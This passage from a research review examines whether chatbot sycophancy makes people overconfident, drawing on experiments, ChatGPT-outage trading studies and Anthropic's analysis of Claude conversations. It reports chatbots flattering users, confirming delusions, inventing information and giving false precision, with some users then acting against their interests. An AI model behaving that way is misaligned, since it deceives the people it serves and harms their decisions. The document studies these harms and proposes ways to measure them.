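If people preferred chatbots that agreed with them more, companies would have a reason to make their products more sycophantic. After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people to rate it and say whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. For 1% of participants, one of these answers determined which chatbot they got.

People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.06 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this was marginally significant. People preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o on all three measures, and the choice of model mattered three to four times as much as sycophancy.

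This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that people rated sycophantic chatbots no better than an ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot in that study already agreed with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of two-option test questions, compared with about 50% for an impartial one. But people rated a less agreeable version worse than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than their baseline. Companies may therefore have little reason to make chatbots either more or less agreeable.

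People might also turn to chatbots for the decisions where agreement does the most harm. Before each of the first nine decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one. People were keener to discuss complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less keen to discuss moral ones. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.20 whether or not people had wanted to discuss the task.

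To find out how typical their baseline chatbot was, the researchers sent the prepared opening messages to more than 50 other models. The baseline was about as sycophantic as the average model, while the more sycophantic version was much more so than any of them, so the baseline results are more relevant to everyday use. Newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. But the comparison covered only each model's first reply, and chatbots may become more agreeable when a user argues back, as the ordinary one did in Naveed and Fain's tests.

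### Risky choices

Seven of the thirty tasks involved risk. In the lottery task, people had a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $3 and stated the smallest guaranteed payment they would accept for it. The savings task involved an account that paid a guaranteed 2% and a fund that had historically returned about 5% a year but could lose money. Across the seven tasks, the gap narrowed by 0.09 standard deviations with the baseline chatbot and widened by 0.05 with the more sycophantic one, but neither change was significant.

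These averages can't show whether people took more risk, because a higher answer is riskier in some tasks and safer in others. For example, it means investing more in the fund in the savings task, but storing more water in case of bad weather in a farming task.

Even within a single task, the gap doesn't measure risk-taking. If a chatbot persuaded everyone to put another $100 into the fund, the gap would stay the same. If it made cautious people more cautious and didn't affect the others, the gap would widen even though people were taking less risk on average. To find out whether a chatbot encourages risk, researchers would need to compare the average amount people invest with and without a chat. They would also need a standard for how much is too much.

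Greater certainty might still affect what people do. In Enke and colleagues' experiments, people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to changes in circumstances, such as a higher wage or a better expected return. As their doubt rose from 0% to 50%, their responses weakened by a third on average. A chatbot that removes doubt might therefore make people respond more strongly to whatever they believe about an investment. But the link between doubt and weaker responses is only a correlation, and responding more strongly is often right.

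### Small stakes and short chats

People had little to lose. The researchers paid each person for one of their ten decisions, chosen at random. If that was the savings task, they paid the value of the $1,000 portfolio after a year, divided by 350. Someone who had kept everything in savings would receive $2.91, and someone who had put everything into a fund that fell 20% would receive $2.29.

Larger stakes might not have changed people's confidence much. Enke and colleagues found that multiplying incentives by ten had no meaningful effect on how unsure people were. But their participants had no chatbot, and even ten times a few dollars is far less than people risk when they invest their savings or leave a job.

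The chats were also short, and the chatbots had instructions to keep their replies to about two sentences. When the researchers removed this instruction and regenerated the first replies, the new replies were twice as long but no more one-sided. The baseline chatbot's effect did not fade over the hour that people typically spent on the experiment. It narrowed the gap by 0.18 in the first five tasks and by 0.24 in the last five, and the difference was not significant. But each chat was about a new problem, so the experiment couldn't detect the kind of spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated, in which a user keeps returning to the same belief.

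Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have more influence on questions tied to people's identities, such as politics. It may also have more influence on plans people have made themselves. The participants had only just learned about each task, so the chatbot could help by clearing up misunderstandings. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.36 when people had got a question about the instructions wrong and by 0.19 when they hadn't, though this difference could be due to chance. Someone who has spent months planning a business has fewer simple misunderstandings to clear up and more reason to want the chatbot to agree.

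## Trading during ChatGPT outages, and what conversation logs add

Most of the experiments so far involved short conversations and small sums. Economists have also studied the stock market during ChatGPT outages. They can see real trades and later prices, but not what the chatbot told anyone. Researchers who analyse chat logs can see a chatbot agreeing with people but rarely learn what happened next.

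### What an outage can reveal

Blankespoor and colleagues found in their survey that active traders were more likely to use AI, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. An unexpected outage avoids this problem because it cuts off every user at once, whatever their plans, as Yahoo's shutdown of its data interface did. If trading falls during an outage and nothing else changes, some of the usual trading must depend on ChatGPT. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event substitutes for random assignment.

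On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 p.m. New York time and stayed down past the market's close at 4 p.m. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) divides that afternoon into 40 five-minute intervals. It compares each stock's trading in each interval with its trading at the same time on the previous five trading days, leaving out March 15 because ChatGPT also failed that day.

This comparison assumes that the market doesn't cause the outages. If investors rushed to ask about a crash and overloaded ChatGPT, trading would have been unusual even without the outage. Xiaoxue He found causes for 11 of the 21 outages in the study, such as database faults and power failures, and none had an obvious link to the market. The comparison also assumes that, without an outage, people would have traded about as much as they did on the comparison days. That is doubtful for the outage on the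 afternoon of December 26, 2024, because trading is usually light the day after Christmas.

Even a perfect comparison would measure only the effect of losing ChatGPT for a few hours. Some investors may postpone a trade until the next morning, which makes ChatGPT's effect on trading look larger than it is. Others may switch to another chatbot, which makes the effect look smaller. Among the investors in Blankespoor and colleagues' survey who used AI, 75% had used ChatGPT, 37% Google's Gemini and 36% Microsoft's Copilot.

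### Less trading while ChatGPT was down

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume in US stocks fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to about four hours. Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the fall, roughly 10% (Chong, *Generative AI and the stock market*) and roughly 6% (Lee, *Accounting for AI in the stock market*).

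According to Chong, trading volume did not drop until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. The delay is also evidence that the outages reduced trading, since a day that was quiet for other reasons would probably have been quiet from the start. Volume fell more for companies that had just released news, and institutions cut their trading more than individual investors did.

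Xiaoxue He looked only at individual investors, across 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. The study identified their trades by price, because brokers often fill individuals' orders at a fraction of a cent better than the quoted price. During outages, individuals' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades fell by 6.3%, from about 65 to about 61 per stock in an average five-minute interval.

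A 5.6% fall in trading volume is surprisingly large. Only about 4% of the investors Blankespoor and colleagues surveyed used AI for investing every day. If these daily users traded as much as everyone else and all of them stopped during an outage, volume would fall by only about 4%. Less frequent users would add to the fall, and AI users trade more than average, so 5.6% is possible. But when Xiaoxue He ran the same test on the day before each outage, trading was already down by roughly half as much. That earlier fall was not statistically significant, but it could mean that some outages came during quiet spells.

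### Informed trading or shared overreaction

The researchers agree that prices moved less during outages but explain it in opposite ways. Dealers, who stand ready to buy and sell shares, lose money when they trade with someone who knows more than they do, so they protect themselves by widening the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trades moved prices less during outages and that prices varied less. In a 2024 version of the paper, they also found narrower spreads. They concluded that informed investors trade less without ChatGPT, and that trading with its help makes prices reflect more information about companies in the long run.

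Xiaoxue He found similar changes during outages, with spreads 2.5% to 4.4% narrower and prices 9% less volatile, but concluded that ChatGPT makes markets worse. In this account, ChatGPT gives many people the same view of a stock, so they trade and overreact together. When it goes down, they return to trading against recent price moves, which makes it easier for others to buy and sell.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The strongest common movement among stocks in the same industry explained 21% of the variation in their returns when ChatGPT was working, compared with 14% during outages. But a shared view should also have pushed individuals' orders for a stock in the same direction, and those orders were no more one-sided when ChatGPT was working. Xiaoxue He also reports that disagreement about stocks rose during outages, but two of the three measures subtract market-wide trading from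 trading in each stock, so they could rise just because the market as a whole was quieter.

Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% during outages, which is hard to attribute to the absence of one chatbot. The study covers 2,340 stocks, but they all share the same market conditions, so this estimate depends on 21 outages. With so few, a handful of calm afternoons could account for much of the drop.

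Even if ChatGPT does make investors trade in the same direction, that is not evidence that it agrees with them too readily. A chatbot that sided with each user would support one investor's optimism and another's pessimism, leaving them as divided as before. It would push them in the same direction only if most of them already agreed.

AI can also increase trading by making investors disagree. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six leading language models predict stock returns from the same headlines and found that the models often disagreed. Trading, including by individuals, was higher when the models disagreed more. People who consult different chatbots may therefore trade with each other because they received different forecasts, without being more confident than before.

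### Whether prices recover afterwards

Later prices can help distinguish informed trading from overreaction. Suppose heavy selling pushes a $50 share down to $49. If the sellers were right that the company was in trouble, the price should stay near $49 or fall further. If they overreacted, it should climb back toward $50.

The table, calculated from Xiaoxue He's estimates, shows how a share's price changed after five minutes in which individuals only sold or only bought, compared with five minutes in which their purchases and sales balanced.

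| Individuals' trades | ChatGPT | Price after 10 minutes | After 3 days | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | Working | −0.01% | +0.20% | +0.19% |
| All sales | Down | +0.01% | −0.29% | −0.10% |
| All purchases | Working | +0.01% | +0.16% | +0.24% |
| All purchases | Down | +0.01% | −0.39% | −0.05% |

When ChatGPT was working, prices dipped after heavy selling but were higher three days later, as they would be if sellers had overreacted. After heavy selling during outages, prices fell over the following days, so those sellers had chosen better. Xiaoxue He takes this as evidence that ChatGPT encourages overreaction. However, the differences between outages and normal times were significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10), and the five-day difference did not meet even that standard. The three-day result was stronger for the part of selling that earlier trades and price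 changes could not predict.

The results for purchases suggest the opposite. After heavy buying, prices kept rising when ChatGPT was working but fell during outages, so buyers seem to have done better with ChatGPT. The text of Xiaoxue He's paper reports no significant difference for purchases, but its table shows one over three days, significant at the 1% level. The paper focuses on sales because people can sell only what they already own, so their sales may depend more on how they interpret information. But an investor who becomes overconfident about a new idea would usually act on it by buying.

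During outages, prices fell over three days after both heavy selling and heavy buying, which neither explanation predicts. Chance might explain both results. Lopsided trading is more common in stocks with few trades, and both falls could appear if such stocks happened to do badly after several of the outages. When Xiaoxue He repeated the test for sales using the day before each outage, the three-day difference was about two-thirds as large as during the actual outages, and the five-day difference was larger. The test therefore gives only weak support for shared overreaction.

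Timing might explain some of the disagreement between the studies. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses outages and finds that prices absorb information more slowly when ChatGPT is down. It estimates that ChatGPT's benefit to the market peaked around October 2023, about ten and a half months after launch. In its model, wider use eventually does harm because more people make the same mistakes. All of Cheng, Lin and Zhao's outages came before that peak, while a third of Xiaoxue He's came after it.

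Outages may also affect prices differently when investors can switch to another chatbot. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study in which Lu, Xu and Vulicevic examined how stocks responded to news during outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025. They distinguished outages at one company from outages at several. If investors normally switch, losing several chatbots at once should affect prices more than losing one.

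### Evidence from a ban and from hedge funds

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted longer than any outage, and some of its effects were different. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* reports that spreads widened during the ban but narrowed during outages. Financial analysts in Italy also issued fewer and less accurate forecasts during the ban.

Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov (2025) used records of individual accounts to study the same ban. Xiaoxue He's summary of their results says that the ban made investors' holdings more alike and their portfolios more volatile, but did not change their risk-adjusted performance. This bears more directly on risk-taking than the outage studies do, and it suggests that access to ChatGPT made portfolios safer. ChatGPT may have suggested a wider range of investments, for example, which would reduce risk even if it also made people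 more confident.

Trading more with AI does not necessarily mean trading worse, either. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3% to 5% more a year, adjusted for risk, than those that didn't (2% to 4% in another version of the paper). Other types of funds had no significant gain. But hedge funds have specialist staff, so their results are weak evidence of how someone asking a chatbot about a favourite stock would do.

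None of the outage studies had data on prompts, replies or individual investors' accounts, so they can't show whether people traded more because ChatGPT agreed with them, explained the news faster or made investing more enjoyable. Trading fell more for companies with news, which suggests that explaining the news accounts for at least part of the effect.

### What investors ask

Surveys and records of questions show roughly how often users give a chatbot an opinion it could agree with. In Blankespoor and colleagues' survey, the most common uses of AI were explaining or interpreting financial information (44% of users) and defining terms (41%). Among users recruited through Prolific, 27% had asked for a recommendation on a financial decision, and investors with less financial education were more likely to ask. When the researchers made such requests, the chatbots often pointed them to professional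 analysts' ratings and price targets.

The researchers also sorted more than 40,000 questions that customers of the brokerage Public had asked its chatbot, Alpha. Most often, people wanted something explained, as in "How healthy are their margins?" It's hard to tell from such a question what the investor hopes to hear. But the survey can't show how often investors use AI to check a plan they have already made, because the researchers report no such use from it. Someone who already favours a stock may also ask only about its strengths, and then even accurate answers will support her view.

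*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on far more data, with 1.7 million stock-related queries from the first half of 2024 on one of China's largest AI platforms. Users typically started with simple requests, such as asking for stock recommendations, according to CUHK Business School, where one of the researchers works.

In a 2025 version of the paper, Ecker and colleagues found that most of the variation in the answers' characteristics depended on who was asking. This could be because the chatbot adapted to each user's opinions, or because users asked about different things or some asked more skilfully. HEC Paris emphasises skill in its summary, and says users may learn by interacting with the chatbot. The researchers also found that users gave better feedback to answers with more accurate trading signals and were more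 likely to keep using the platform after receiving them. If users rate accurate answers more highly, training on their ratings should encourage less sycophancy, at least for stocks, where people soon find out whether an answer was right.

This study comes closest to linking conversations with the market. When the chatbot's answers about a stock were more positive, the stock tended to do better that day, especially if users gave the answers a thumbs-up or shared them. Fan Wu, one of the researchers, warns that the answers mostly reflect existing market sentiment. A stock that had already risen that morning could prompt more positive questions and answers. The returns are also for the stock itself, so they don't show whether the people who asked about it bought shares or made money.

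### Claude conversations that validate false beliefs

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for harmful agreement across all kinds of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment", in which a chatbot leads someone to hold false beliefs, make judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

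To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for how much they could distort the user's view of reality. About one in 1,300 of all the conversations (0.076%) was rated severe, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. Validating a questionable belief counted as moderate, and failing to challenge a small factual error as mild. The 0.076% therefore probably doesn't include ordinary encouragement for a weak business plan.

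Sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting reality in conversations rated moderate or severe. The second most common was false precision, in which Claude gave specific answers about things nobody could know. This resembles overprecision, and a user who believes such an answer may become overconfident even if she had no opinion beforehand. Most users in these conversations sought validation and built on it, and their beliefs usually became more elaborate as they talked. Chandra and colleagues' simulation has the same feedback between user and chatbot.

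Opus 4.5 then looked for signs that people had adopted the false beliefs, either statements such as "you've opened my eyes" or reports of actions based on the belief. It found such signs in 0.048% of all conversations, about one in 2,100. This rate includes people who only said they were convinced, and Sharma and colleagues don't give a separate rate for those who acted. In one group of about 50 cases, people appeared to have sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions, and some lost money. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended.

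Sharma and colleagues consider the 0.048% a likely lower bound, because people often act later and never mention it. But errors by the AI rater could have inflated the figure. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for two-fifths of the reported rate. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of people's ratings on the four-level scale, but it could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones. The researchers caution against treating their figures as precise.

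In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with signs that someone had adopted a false belief received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so ratings would not have revealed the problem. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values, for example by sending messages that Claude wrote for them, probably because many had come to regret it. Accuracy may have earned better ratings on the Chinese platform because users can see that an answer was bad when the share price falls, while someone who wrongly believes that her colleagues are plotting against her may never find out.

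The logs also have no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, so the researchers can't rule out that some of these people would have reached the same beliefs without Claude. The researchers could examine only one conversation at a time. If someone bought shares because Claude had praised the idea and then lost money, they would find out only if that person returned to the same chat and said so.

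## How a study could measure the effect

No study so far has followed people from an AI's agreement through to unjustified confidence, a bigger stake and a loss. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* comes closest, with real choices and a no-AI control, but the researchers controlled only the chatbots' instructions, not how often the chatbots agreed with right and wrong answers. Participants also weren't paid for accurate confidence ratings, because many of the tasks had no correct answer. A laboratory experiment that uses only questions with known answers could address both problems. Studies of investors could then test whether the results hold when people risk their own money.

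### Why everyday conversations mislead

Comparing the answers a chatbot agreed with to the ones it disagreed with in ordinary conversations is not enough to show that agreement raises confidence. A good advisor agrees more often with people who are right, and people are usually surer when they are right, so people would tend to be surer of the answers it agreed with even if its agreement had no effect.

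A study that measures confidence only after people hear the advice can mistake a difference that already existed for an effect of agreement. Suppose an investor answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, each with two options. She is 90% confident and 90% accurate on the easy ones, and 50% confident and 50% accurate on the hard ones. An advisor who is right 80% of the time on both kinds will agree with 37 of her easy answers and 25 of her hard ones. Even before she hears the advice, her confidence averages 74% on the answers the advisor will agree with and 64% on the rest.

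Measuring confidence beforehand as well would fix that mistake, but the comparison would make agreement look harmless. Ninety percent of the answers this advisor agrees with are right, so she should become more confident when it agrees. The comparison wouldn't show how she responds to an advisor that agrees with wrong answers as readily as right ones.

The problem is most severe when the AI is always right. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment on the detail and tone of AI answers, included a task in which the AI always gave the correct answer. The AI therefore supported participants' first opinion only when they were right, which was in 63% of trials. This suited the experiment's purpose, but a study using this task couldn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of being right.

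### A forecast, a probability and a stake

In the proposed experiment, a participant sees a price chart and some facts from the recent past about a real company, with the name removed. She forecasts whether its shares beat the market over the following month, states how likely she is to be right (from 50% to 100%), and stakes a percentage of a $20 bankroll on her answer at even money. Then she either hears from an AI or spends the same time without one, and gives a final forecast, probability and stake. She does this for five companies.

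The study has to use past share prices because the computer must know immediately whether the participant's first answer is right. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) instead gave people a forecasting assistant instructed to be biased while seeming objective, but with real forecasts nobody knows who is right until the event happens. A chatbot may recognise a company from its training data, so the researchers should choose months after that data ends and block web searches.

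Participants shouldn't learn their results until the end of the study. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, chatbots that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and chatbots that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Immediate feedback would therefore teach participants to discount a bad advisor sooner than investors and people changing jobs usually can. A later version could add feedback to see how much it helps.

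### Randomising agreement separately for right and wrong answers

After the participant submits her first answer, the computer checks it and randomly decides whether the AI will agree, using one probability for right answers and another for wrong ones. The researchers assign each participant to one of five groups.

| Group | Between the first and final answers |
|---|---|
| No-AI control | She writes down her reasons and reconsiders |
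| Baseline chatbot | She discusses her answer with an ordinary chatbot |
| Selective advisor | The AI agrees with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones |
| Indiscriminate advisor | The AI agrees with 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones |
| Facts only | She sees the facts the indiscriminate advisor would have given, without its verdict |

The selective advisor agrees at the same rates as the independent advisor in the first worked example. The indiscriminate advisor is equally likely to agree with right and wrong answers, so if participants' first answers are right 60% of the time, an answer it agrees with is still 60% likely to be right.

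Within each group, chance alone determines which wrong answers the AI agrees with. The researchers can therefore compare people's confidence in wrong answers the AI agreed with and wrong answers it didn't, which would show directly how much false confirmation raises confidence. They can make the same comparison for right answers.

Psychologists have already used this method with simpler tasks. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard from simulated advisors. One advisor agreed with 79% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones, so its agreement was slight evidence that an answer was wrong. People who received no feedback said they trusted advisors more when the advisors agreed with them often, but not when the advisors were more accurate. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) used the same 80/20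 and 80/80 rates as the advisors in the table in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*. In their dot task, people became about 5 percentage points more accurate after advice from the 80/20 advisor and about 1 point less accurate after advice from the 80/80 advisor.

To measure overconfidence, a study needs to check whether people's answers are correct, as well as randomise whether the AI agrees with them. In *What's the Difference?*, 81 people diagnosed patients from short descriptions, and a scripted AI voice confirmed half of their choices and contradicted the rest. Confidence rose after confirmation and barely changed after contradiction. People changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of cases after confirmation and 45.7% after contradiction. But the researchers did not count any diagnosis as correct, so they couldn't tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

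### Separating endorsement from facts

An agreeing reply usually contains reasons as well as an endorsement. For each company, the researchers would collect true facts that favour a rise and others that favour a fall. The indiscriminate advisor might write, "You're right. Sales grew 12% and the company has little debt." The facts-only group would see only the second sentence. If confidence rises equally in both groups, the selection of facts explains the increase and the endorsement adds nothing.

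The facts alone may well increase overconfidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were 49.8% accurate after they saw an AI's prediction and 48.8% accurate after they also saw its explanation, but their confidence rose.

The control group writes down its reasons because, as Heath and Gonzalez found, explaining a choice can make people surer of it.

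The simulated advisors should give one fixed reply instead of holding an open conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain that random assignment to a chatbot measures the effect of being assigned to it, not the effect of the conversation that follows. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned to a rude chatbot, but their conversations differ greatly because the therapist calms it down and the troll provokes it. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, but the advisors may similarly have flattered people who were already inclined to agree. The baseline group does have open conversations, so the researchers should compare the whole group with the control group and not sort its members by how agreeable their chats were.

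Using simulated advisors also means deceiving participants, because the advisors sometimes endorse answers the researchers know are wrong. Jones and colleagues warned people in the consent form that the study required some deception, and explained everything afterwards. Using old, anonymous share prices limits the harm, since nobody leaves with a false belief about a company whose shares they might buy.

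### Paying people to state honest probabilities

If the researchers paid more for higher confidence whenever an answer was right, people would exaggerate. The usual solution is the binarised scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, introduced. The participant's stated probability determines her chance of winning a fixed prize. If she says that her answer has a probability *q* of being right, her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. If she really believes the probability is *p*, she expects to win with probability

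p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

She controls only the last term, which is zero when she reports what she believes. Her chance of losing on each question equals her Brier score. Because the prize is fixed, anyone who wants the best chance of winning does best by reporting honestly, whether they are cautious or like to gamble.

*Paired-Uniform Scoring* (Wilson and Vespa, 2016) explains the rule without formulas, while keeping the chances of winning exactly the same. A participant states a percentage, and the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If her answer is right, she wins if her percentage is higher than at least one of the numbers, and if it is wrong, she wins if her percentage is lower than at least one of them.

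The rule works less well in practice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability of an event and asked them to report it back. When students could see how each report affected their chances of winning, 41.5% of reports were false. When the researchers said only that honesty gave the best chance, 21.7% of reports were false. The false reports in the first group tended toward 50%. One reason may be that misreporting barely lowers the chance of winning. Someone who believes the probability is 80% has an 84% chance of winning if she says so and an 83% chance if she says 70%.

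This bias would hide overconfidence. If everyone moved their reports a fifth of the way toward 50%, a real rise in confidence from 70% to 80% would look like a rise from 66% to 74%. Danz and colleagues showed how much this bias can matter by repeating a well-known study in which men were more overconfident than women. They found the difference only when participants didn't see the numerical incentives.

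The rule may also cause problems in online studies. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* that it produced larger errors than asking people without paying them for accuracy.

The best compromise is probably to use the rule but tell participants only that honest answers give them the best chance, with the details available on request. In Danz and colleagues' experiment, one of 60 students asked for them. The researchers should also include a few questions with known odds, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag, to measure how far each group's reports drift toward 50%. They should pay each person for either one of her reported probabilities or her bets, chosen at random, so that she can't use one to offset losses on the other.

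### Three outcomes

The main outcome is the change in the calibration gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Suppose that in the group with the indiscriminate advisor, average confidence rises from 70% to 78% and accuracy rises from 60% to 61%. The gap has grown by 7 points. If it grows by 2 points in the control group, the estimated effect of the advisor is 5 points.

The second outcome is the change in the stake. A bigger stake isn't necessarily a mistake, so the third outcome is the money lost compared with the best stake for the true odds. A single answer is either right or wrong, so the researchers have to estimate these odds from the share of right answers among all answers given the same treatment. Under Kelly's rule, the best stake is 71% of the bankroll after the selective advisor agrees and 20% after the indiscriminate one does. If someone also stakes 71% after the indiscriminate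 advisor agrees, her bankroll shrinks by about 16% per bet in the long run, instead of growing by 2% as it would with a 20% stake.

Someone who enjoys gambling may reasonably risk more than Kelly's rule recommends over five small bets, so the researchers could also ask participants to bet on a coin with a stated 60% chance of heads. If a participant stakes 25% on the coin and 50% on answers that are right 60% of the time, her taste for risk can't explain the difference. This check matters because Haghani and Dewey's players bet erratically even when they knew the odds.

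### How many participants

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting (δ) and on how much the outcome varies between people (its standard deviation, σ):

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. For a 5-point change in the calibration gap and a standard deviation of 30 points, the formula gives

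2 × 7.85 × 900 / 25 ≈ 565

so the five groups would need about 2,825 people. If a tenth of them left before giving a final rating, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,140.

A study could sensibly aim to detect a 5-point change in the calibration gap, because the gap grew by about 6 points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. It grew by little more than 1 point in their third, but detecting a 1-point change would take about 14,000 people per group.

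The standard deviation of 30 is an assumption, but data from Jones and colleagues suggest it is reasonable. When they tested their questions on 90 students, the standard deviation was 25.7 points for confidence and 49.9 for accuracy, counting each answer as 0 or 100. If confidence and accuracy were unrelated, the calibration gap would have a standard deviation of about 56 on one question and about 25 when averaged over five. The true figure would be somewhat higher because some people are overconfident on every question. This study's outcome is the change in the gap, which varies as much as the gap itself if the first and final gaps have a correlation of 0.5. A pilot study should check these assumptions, since a standard deviation of 20 would reduce the required sample to about 250 per group.

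Testing several comparisons requires more participants. If the researchers planned three and divided the 5% risk of a false alarm among them, they would need about 754 people per group.

### Shifting confidence at random

Even if agreement raises both confidence and stakes, the higher confidence may not have caused the higher stakes, because agreement might also make people feel they have permission to gamble. Croom's indirect path has the same problem. To test whether confidence raises stakes, the researchers have to randomly vary confidence by some means other than agreement.

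One way to change people's confidence is to tell a random half of the indiscriminate group, after the AI replies, that it agrees with 80% of answers whether they are right or wrong. Another is Gödker and colleagues' method, in which the computer sells players' winning or losing stocks. The warning may also make people distrust the whole experiment, and selling winners may also make them feel they are playing with someone else's money. These side effects differ, so confidence is probably what changes the stakes if they change by the same amount per point of confidence with both methods.

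For example, suppose the warning lowers confidence by 10 points and stakes by 8% of the bankroll, or 0.8% per point. If agreement raises confidence by 5 points, the added confidence should raise stakes by about 4% of the bankroll. If stakes actually rise by 10% of the bankroll, something other than confidence must account for the remaining 6%.

### Results that would count against the hypothesis

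The researchers should say before they start which results would prove them wrong. With 565 people per group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 3.5 points. If the calibration gap grew by the same amount with the indiscriminate advisor as in the control group, they could rule out an effect of 5 points, but not one of 2 or 3.

Other results would contradict only part of the hypothesis. If the gap grew but stakes stayed the same, agreement would make people overconfident without making them take more risk. If stakes rose but came closer to the best stake, agreement would have helped people who had been staking too little. If randomly assigned changes in confidence didn't affect stakes, something other than confidence would have to explain any extra risk-taking after agreement. And if only the simulated advisor had an effect, and not the baseline chatbot, the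 danger would exist in principle but not in ordinary products, as Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest.

### A trial at a brokerage

A brokerage with an AI assistant could run a similar experiment with real trades. Customers who consent would tell the assistant what they plan to buy or sell, how much, and how likely they think the trade is to beat the market over the next month. The brokerage would randomly assign each customer to receive the assistant's ordinary reply, a reply that gives the best reasons for and against the trade, or no comment. The customer would then state the probability again and decide whether to go ahead.

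It would be wrong to give unjustified endorsements to people who are risking their savings, so the trial should only reduce agreement from its ordinary level. If ordinary agreement makes customers overconfident, those who receive balanced replies should become less confident, make smaller trades and lose less. If they trade just as much, or trade less but get no better results, that would count against the hypothesis.

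The researchers should assign each customer, rather than each trade, to one type of reply, because someone who gets a balanced reply on Monday may remember it when considering another trade on Tuesday. They should also track trades that customers proposed but didn't make. Otherwise, they would compare only the trades customers made after getting advice, and the mix of those trades may differ between groups.

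*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) provides a model for consent. Reddit users who had posted toxic comments agreed to take part, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to chatbot conversations or a control group. The researchers followed their behaviour on the site and found that the conversations produced no significant change.

To protect customers further, the brokerage could cap each trade at 5% of the account, exclude options and borrowed money, and let an independent board stop the trial if one group did clearly worse. The cap might hide the largest and most harmful trades, so the researchers should record how much each customer asked to trade before it applied. The brokerage may earn more when customers trade more, which is a reason for outside researchers to register the analysis in advance and publish whatever they find.

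An effect on losses is harder to detect than an effect on trading, because investment returns vary so much. If shares' monthly returns relative to the market have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, detecting a difference of half a point would take about 9,000 trades in each group, and more if customers bought the same shares in the same month. Customers who agree to take part may also be more careful than the rest, and may trade more cautiously because they know they are being watched.

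### Conversation logs linked to trades

A brokerage could also study past conversations by linking its assistant's logs to customers' trades, with the customers' permission. This is cheaper than a trial and covers ordinary behaviour, but agreement isn't randomly assigned. The assistant may agree more with sensible plans, and confident customers may word their plans more persuasively.

Chatbots' randomness offers a partial solution, because the same message can produce different replies. The researchers could send a customer's opening message to the same model 20 times to estimate how likely it was to endorse the plan. If it endorsed the plan 14 times, the estimate would be 70%. They could then compare customers whose messages had about the same chance of endorsement but who happened to receive different replies. If those who received an endorsement traded no more than the others, that would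 count against the hypothesis.

This method works only for the first reply, because the rest of the conversation depends on how the customer responds. The researchers also need the exact version of the model, its instructions and any customer information it had. Customers may trade through other accounts that the researchers can't see. Even with names removed, conversations about money can reveal a great deal about a person, so the brokerage should classify them with software and give the researchers only the results.

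### The GPT-4o update as a natural experiment

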